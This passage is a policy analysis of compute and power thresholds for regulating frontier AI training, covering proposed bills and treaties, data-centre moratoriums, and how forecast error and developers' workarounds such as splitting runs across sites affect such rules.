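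Tests of ability don't go out of date as chips improve, but nobody can apply them to a model that doesn't exist yet. They are also hard to word. One precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the bill's sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can automate such research. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use. A court might read "automate" more narrowly, but a developer who guessed wrong could face up to 20 years in prison.

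Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give thresholds. Those four, all from 2025, are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The last column converts the threshold for each ban into power, assuming H100s and the other conditions of the earlier worked example.

| Proposal | Would ban | Would license or monitor | Power at the level of the ban |
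|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | – | 4 MW for 90 days |
| Scher and colleagues | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs above 10²² FLOP; 16 or more H100s | 0.4 MW for 90 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | Runs above 10²⁷ FLOP; clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP; clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 13 MW for the cluster |
| Aguirre | Runs above 10²⁷ FLOP; clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP; clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 131 MW for the cluster |

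In the last two proposals, the limit on speed can matter more than the limit on total operations. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a cluster would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP if that peak were at Miotti and colleagues' limit, and nine and a half months if it were at Aguirre's.

The American bill with a power threshold is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate six months before the superintelligence bill. A site of any power counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". A site also counts if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it either can supply at least 20 kW to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

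The extra conditions are sensible because two eight-chip H100 servers need slightly more than 20 kW, while racks of ordinary servers often need less. But a cryptocurrency mine above 20 MW that cools its machines by submerging them in liquid would also meet the definition. The 20 MW figure refers to capacity, not average draw.

### Four units compared

| Unit | What it captures | Who can measure it | How it ages | Innocent activity it catches |
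|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per training run | The size of one run | The developer, whose records others must check | The same ability takes fewer FLOP each year | Large scientific models, such as weather models |
| Number or speed of chips | The most a cluster could do | Chip sellers, owners and inspectors | A fixed number of chips allows more computing each year; a fixed speed doesn't | Clusters that only run finished models |
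| Megawatts at a site | Roughly how many chips a site can run | The utility, or an inspector with a meter | Each megawatt allows about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much computing each year | Ordinary data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| Annual energy | Everything a site did in a year | The utility, after the year ends | At the same rate as megawatts | Any site with a moderate, steady load |

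FLOP per run comes closest to the activity that regulators want to limit. But a fixed FLOP threshold becomes less suitable over time, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models without crossing it and cheaper computing lets many more developers reach it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 42 MW today would take 4 to 8 MW in five years, so a rule written for a handful of companies could eventually cover hundreds.

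Chips are easier to count than operations because they pass from a factory to a buyer and then sit in a building. But a list of chips doesn't show whether a cluster is used for training or only for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest separating the two uses by limiting how fast chips can exchange data. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that many groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would have to check the wiring, but they would not need to see the company's code.

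Annual energy is the weakest of the four units, because a limit low enough to cover the 91 GWh training run in the worked example would also cover hundreds of ordinary data centres.

### A 50 MW threshold over five years

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run at a site that draws more than 50 MW on average. At 1.3 kW per chip, 50 MW can power about 38,500 H100s, which can do 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The table shows how the largest unlicensed run grows if computing per watt rises by a factor of 1.4 a year (slow) or 1.6 (fast). It also shows the power needed to repeat the training of Grok 4 in the same time.

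| Years later | Largest unlicensed 90-day run, slow | Largest unlicensed 90-day run, fast | Power for a Grok 4 run, slow | Power for a Grok 4 run, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 93 MW | 81 MW |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 66 MW | 51 MW |
| 3 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 47 MW | 32 MW |
| 4 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 34 MW | 20 MW |
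| 5 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 12 × 10²⁶ | 24 MW | 12 MW |

At either rate, a developer could repeat the Grok 4 run without a licence in the third year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, then after one year a 90-day run just under 50 MW could produce a model as capable as Grok 4.

The threshold would probably still cover the largest training runs at any given time, because the power they use has been doubling every year. It could therefore help a government monitor the few leading developers, but it would not keep every developer below a certain level of AI capability.

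Developers could also avoid the threshold on purpose. Training at 49 MW for 180 days gives 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and splitting the run between two sites at 49 MW each gives the same total in 90 days. In a treaty, the threshold would allow more computing in countries with more efficient chips.

### Would scarce power give governments time?

A power shortage might slow frontier training even without a legal limit, giving governments time to write rules. This would happen only if the largest training runs kept needing more power, supply fell behind, and developers found no way around the shortage. Governments would also have to use the extra time to write the rules.

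Recent growth supports the first condition, and long waits for grid connections and turbines partly support the second. The best evidence on how developers respond to delay is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. It models the finances of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries and finds that how soon a site can start running affects returns more than any other outside factor considered. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay costs roughly $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million.

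Delay therefore hurts developers, but also gives them a strong reason to get around the shortage. On these figures, a company that could start a year sooner by paying twice as much for electricity would gain about $109 million. This makes on-site gas generation attractive even when it is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, counting sites that generate their own power. OpenAI powered the first 147 MW at its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues relied mostly on public data and warn that many of their assumptions are contestable. They also describe 100 MW as too small for frontier training today, so delay could cost a leading developer much more.

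Companies can also give training priority over other uses. If the power for the largest run kept doubling every year from Grok 4's 130 MW in 2025, it would reach about 4.2 GW in 2030. Berkeley Lab projects that American data centres will use an average of 74 GW that year. Even if a shortage cut that by a third, the run would need less than a tenth of what remained.

A single company has less room to do this. If it uses a third of its power for training, it can double that amount by halving what it uses for experiments and inference. That makes up for only one year of growth at the recent rate, and it takes computing away from paying customers.

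Recent trends suggest that if power for the largest training runs stopped growing and everything else continued, developers would take four years to reach the level of "effective" computing they would otherwise reach in three. Effective computing is measured by what older algorithms would have needed for the same result. The computing used in frontier training has grown fivefold a year, and more power accounts for a factor of two. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective computing grows 15-fold a year, or 7.5-fold without the growth in power. If the only growth came from chips improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, developers would take 5.7 years to reach the same level.

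A complete freeze in training power would therefore give governments one to three years. A real shortage would probably give them less, because power would still grow, but more slowly. It could give them more if developers had too little computing left for the experiments that improve algorithms.

It would also be risky for a government to plan around such a delay, because it would be relying on forecasts of supply and demand, which can change sharply within months, as BloombergNEF's did. The shortage could end before anyone had written the rules.

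### Would pausing construction restrain training?

A government could instead create the shortage. The moratorium bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release. Its sponsors present it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" to protect humanity.

People more often propose a pause for reasons other than AI safety. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, a critique of the bill, reports proposals for data centre moratoriums in at least 12 state legislatures and notes that Sanders is one of the few politicians to justify one on AI safety grounds. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a time-limited national pause, mainly so that states and utility regulators can write rules to protect local residents.

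The moratorium bill mixes these aims. Before construction could resume, Congress would also have to ensure that data centres create union jobs, don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and have the consent of affected communities. Even if Congress passed a strict AI safety law, the pause would continue until it had met the other conditions.

Existing sites would limit the bill's effect on training. The chips at Colossus 2 could do about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, nearly seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. How much computing existing sites could do in later years depends on what the bill's ban on upgrades covers. If "upgrading" includes replacing chips, which seems likely because the definition of a data centre includes its equipment, these sites could not keep up with new hardware. If it covers only buildings and power supply, a site could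 install newer chips and do 5 to 10 times as much computing on the same power after five years.

Refusing grid connections would do less than banning construction, because developers could still build sites with their own gas turbines. Even if that doubled their electricity costs, a 100 MW site would lose only about 4% of its lifetime value.

Developers could also build abroad. In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second of ten countries for returns, but a one-year delay drops it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Moving would take time, though, because a comparable project takes an estimated 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany. The United States also had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in 2025. An American pause could therefore slow frontier training worldwide for a few years, unless developers devoted more of their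 existing chips to it.

The moratorium bill tries to prevent relocation by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. The ban would make it much harder to build in those countries with American chips, but it would not stop China from using Huawei's. It would probably also apply to allies such as Canada and Finland unless they passed similar rules on subsidies, union labour and local consent.

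A construction pause also affects everything else that data centres do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a warning from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, that a pause "risks rationing access to digital services". The coalition has an interest in opposing a pause, but if capacity ran short, the companies would decide what to ration, and they could protect training by cutting services to customers. The superintelligence bill is better targeted in this respect because it would pause advanced models directly and leave other computing alone.

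Neither bill has become law. Most lawmakers of both parties rejected a construction moratorium when Sanders proposed it, according to Fortune (2026). Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause on AI development without an international agreement. The superintelligence bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement.

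### Rules that tolerate forecast error

Revising the threshold regularly is the simplest protection against a bad forecast. To keep a 50 MW threshold equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator would have to cut it to about 9 MW after five years if chips improved 1.4-fold a year, and to about 5 MW if they improved 1.6-fold. If a law fixed the slower schedule and chips improved at the faster rate, developers could do almost twice as much computing as intended by the fifth year. Reviewing the threshold every year would keep the error near 14%.

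LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, recommends that legislation require reviews, name a body to update the rules and give it the information and expertise it needs. It also advises using computing thresholds as a first filter, followed by tests of what a model can do. That would avoid burdening a harmless weather model merely because its training run was large.

A rule can also use a range instead of a single threshold. In the worked example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s uses between 27 and 190 GWh, depending on the assumptions. A regulator could exempt H100 sites that use less than 27 GWh, require the others to declare their chips and training runs, and use those records to decide whether a run had broken the rules. Newer chips would need different figures.

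Triggers based on measurements also avoid errors in forecasts. Suppose Texas had planned to restrict new data centres in the first year that peak demand passed 110 GW. A rule based on ERCOT's forecast of about 112 GW would have taken effect this year, even though metered demand stayed below 100 GW. Similarly, a treaty's power limit could fall whenever a more efficient chip goes on sale, so negotiators wouldn't have to guess how efficient chips will be in 2030.

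Under the superintelligence bill, the pause ends when the new department is ready, so its drafters didn't have to predict how long that would take. But a government that liked the pause could prolong it by not hiring staff for the department.

The moratorium bill's reporting rules could be useful even without the moratorium. The Energy Department would publish each AI data centre's energy use every quarter and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. A 90-day training run would stand out more in quarterly figures than in yearly ones. An unexplained rise would give inspectors a reason to visit the site and check how the operator had used its chips. If the rise turned out to come from ordinary customers, the government would only have wasted a visit, whereas a law that treated the rise as proof of a violation could send an innocent developer to prison.
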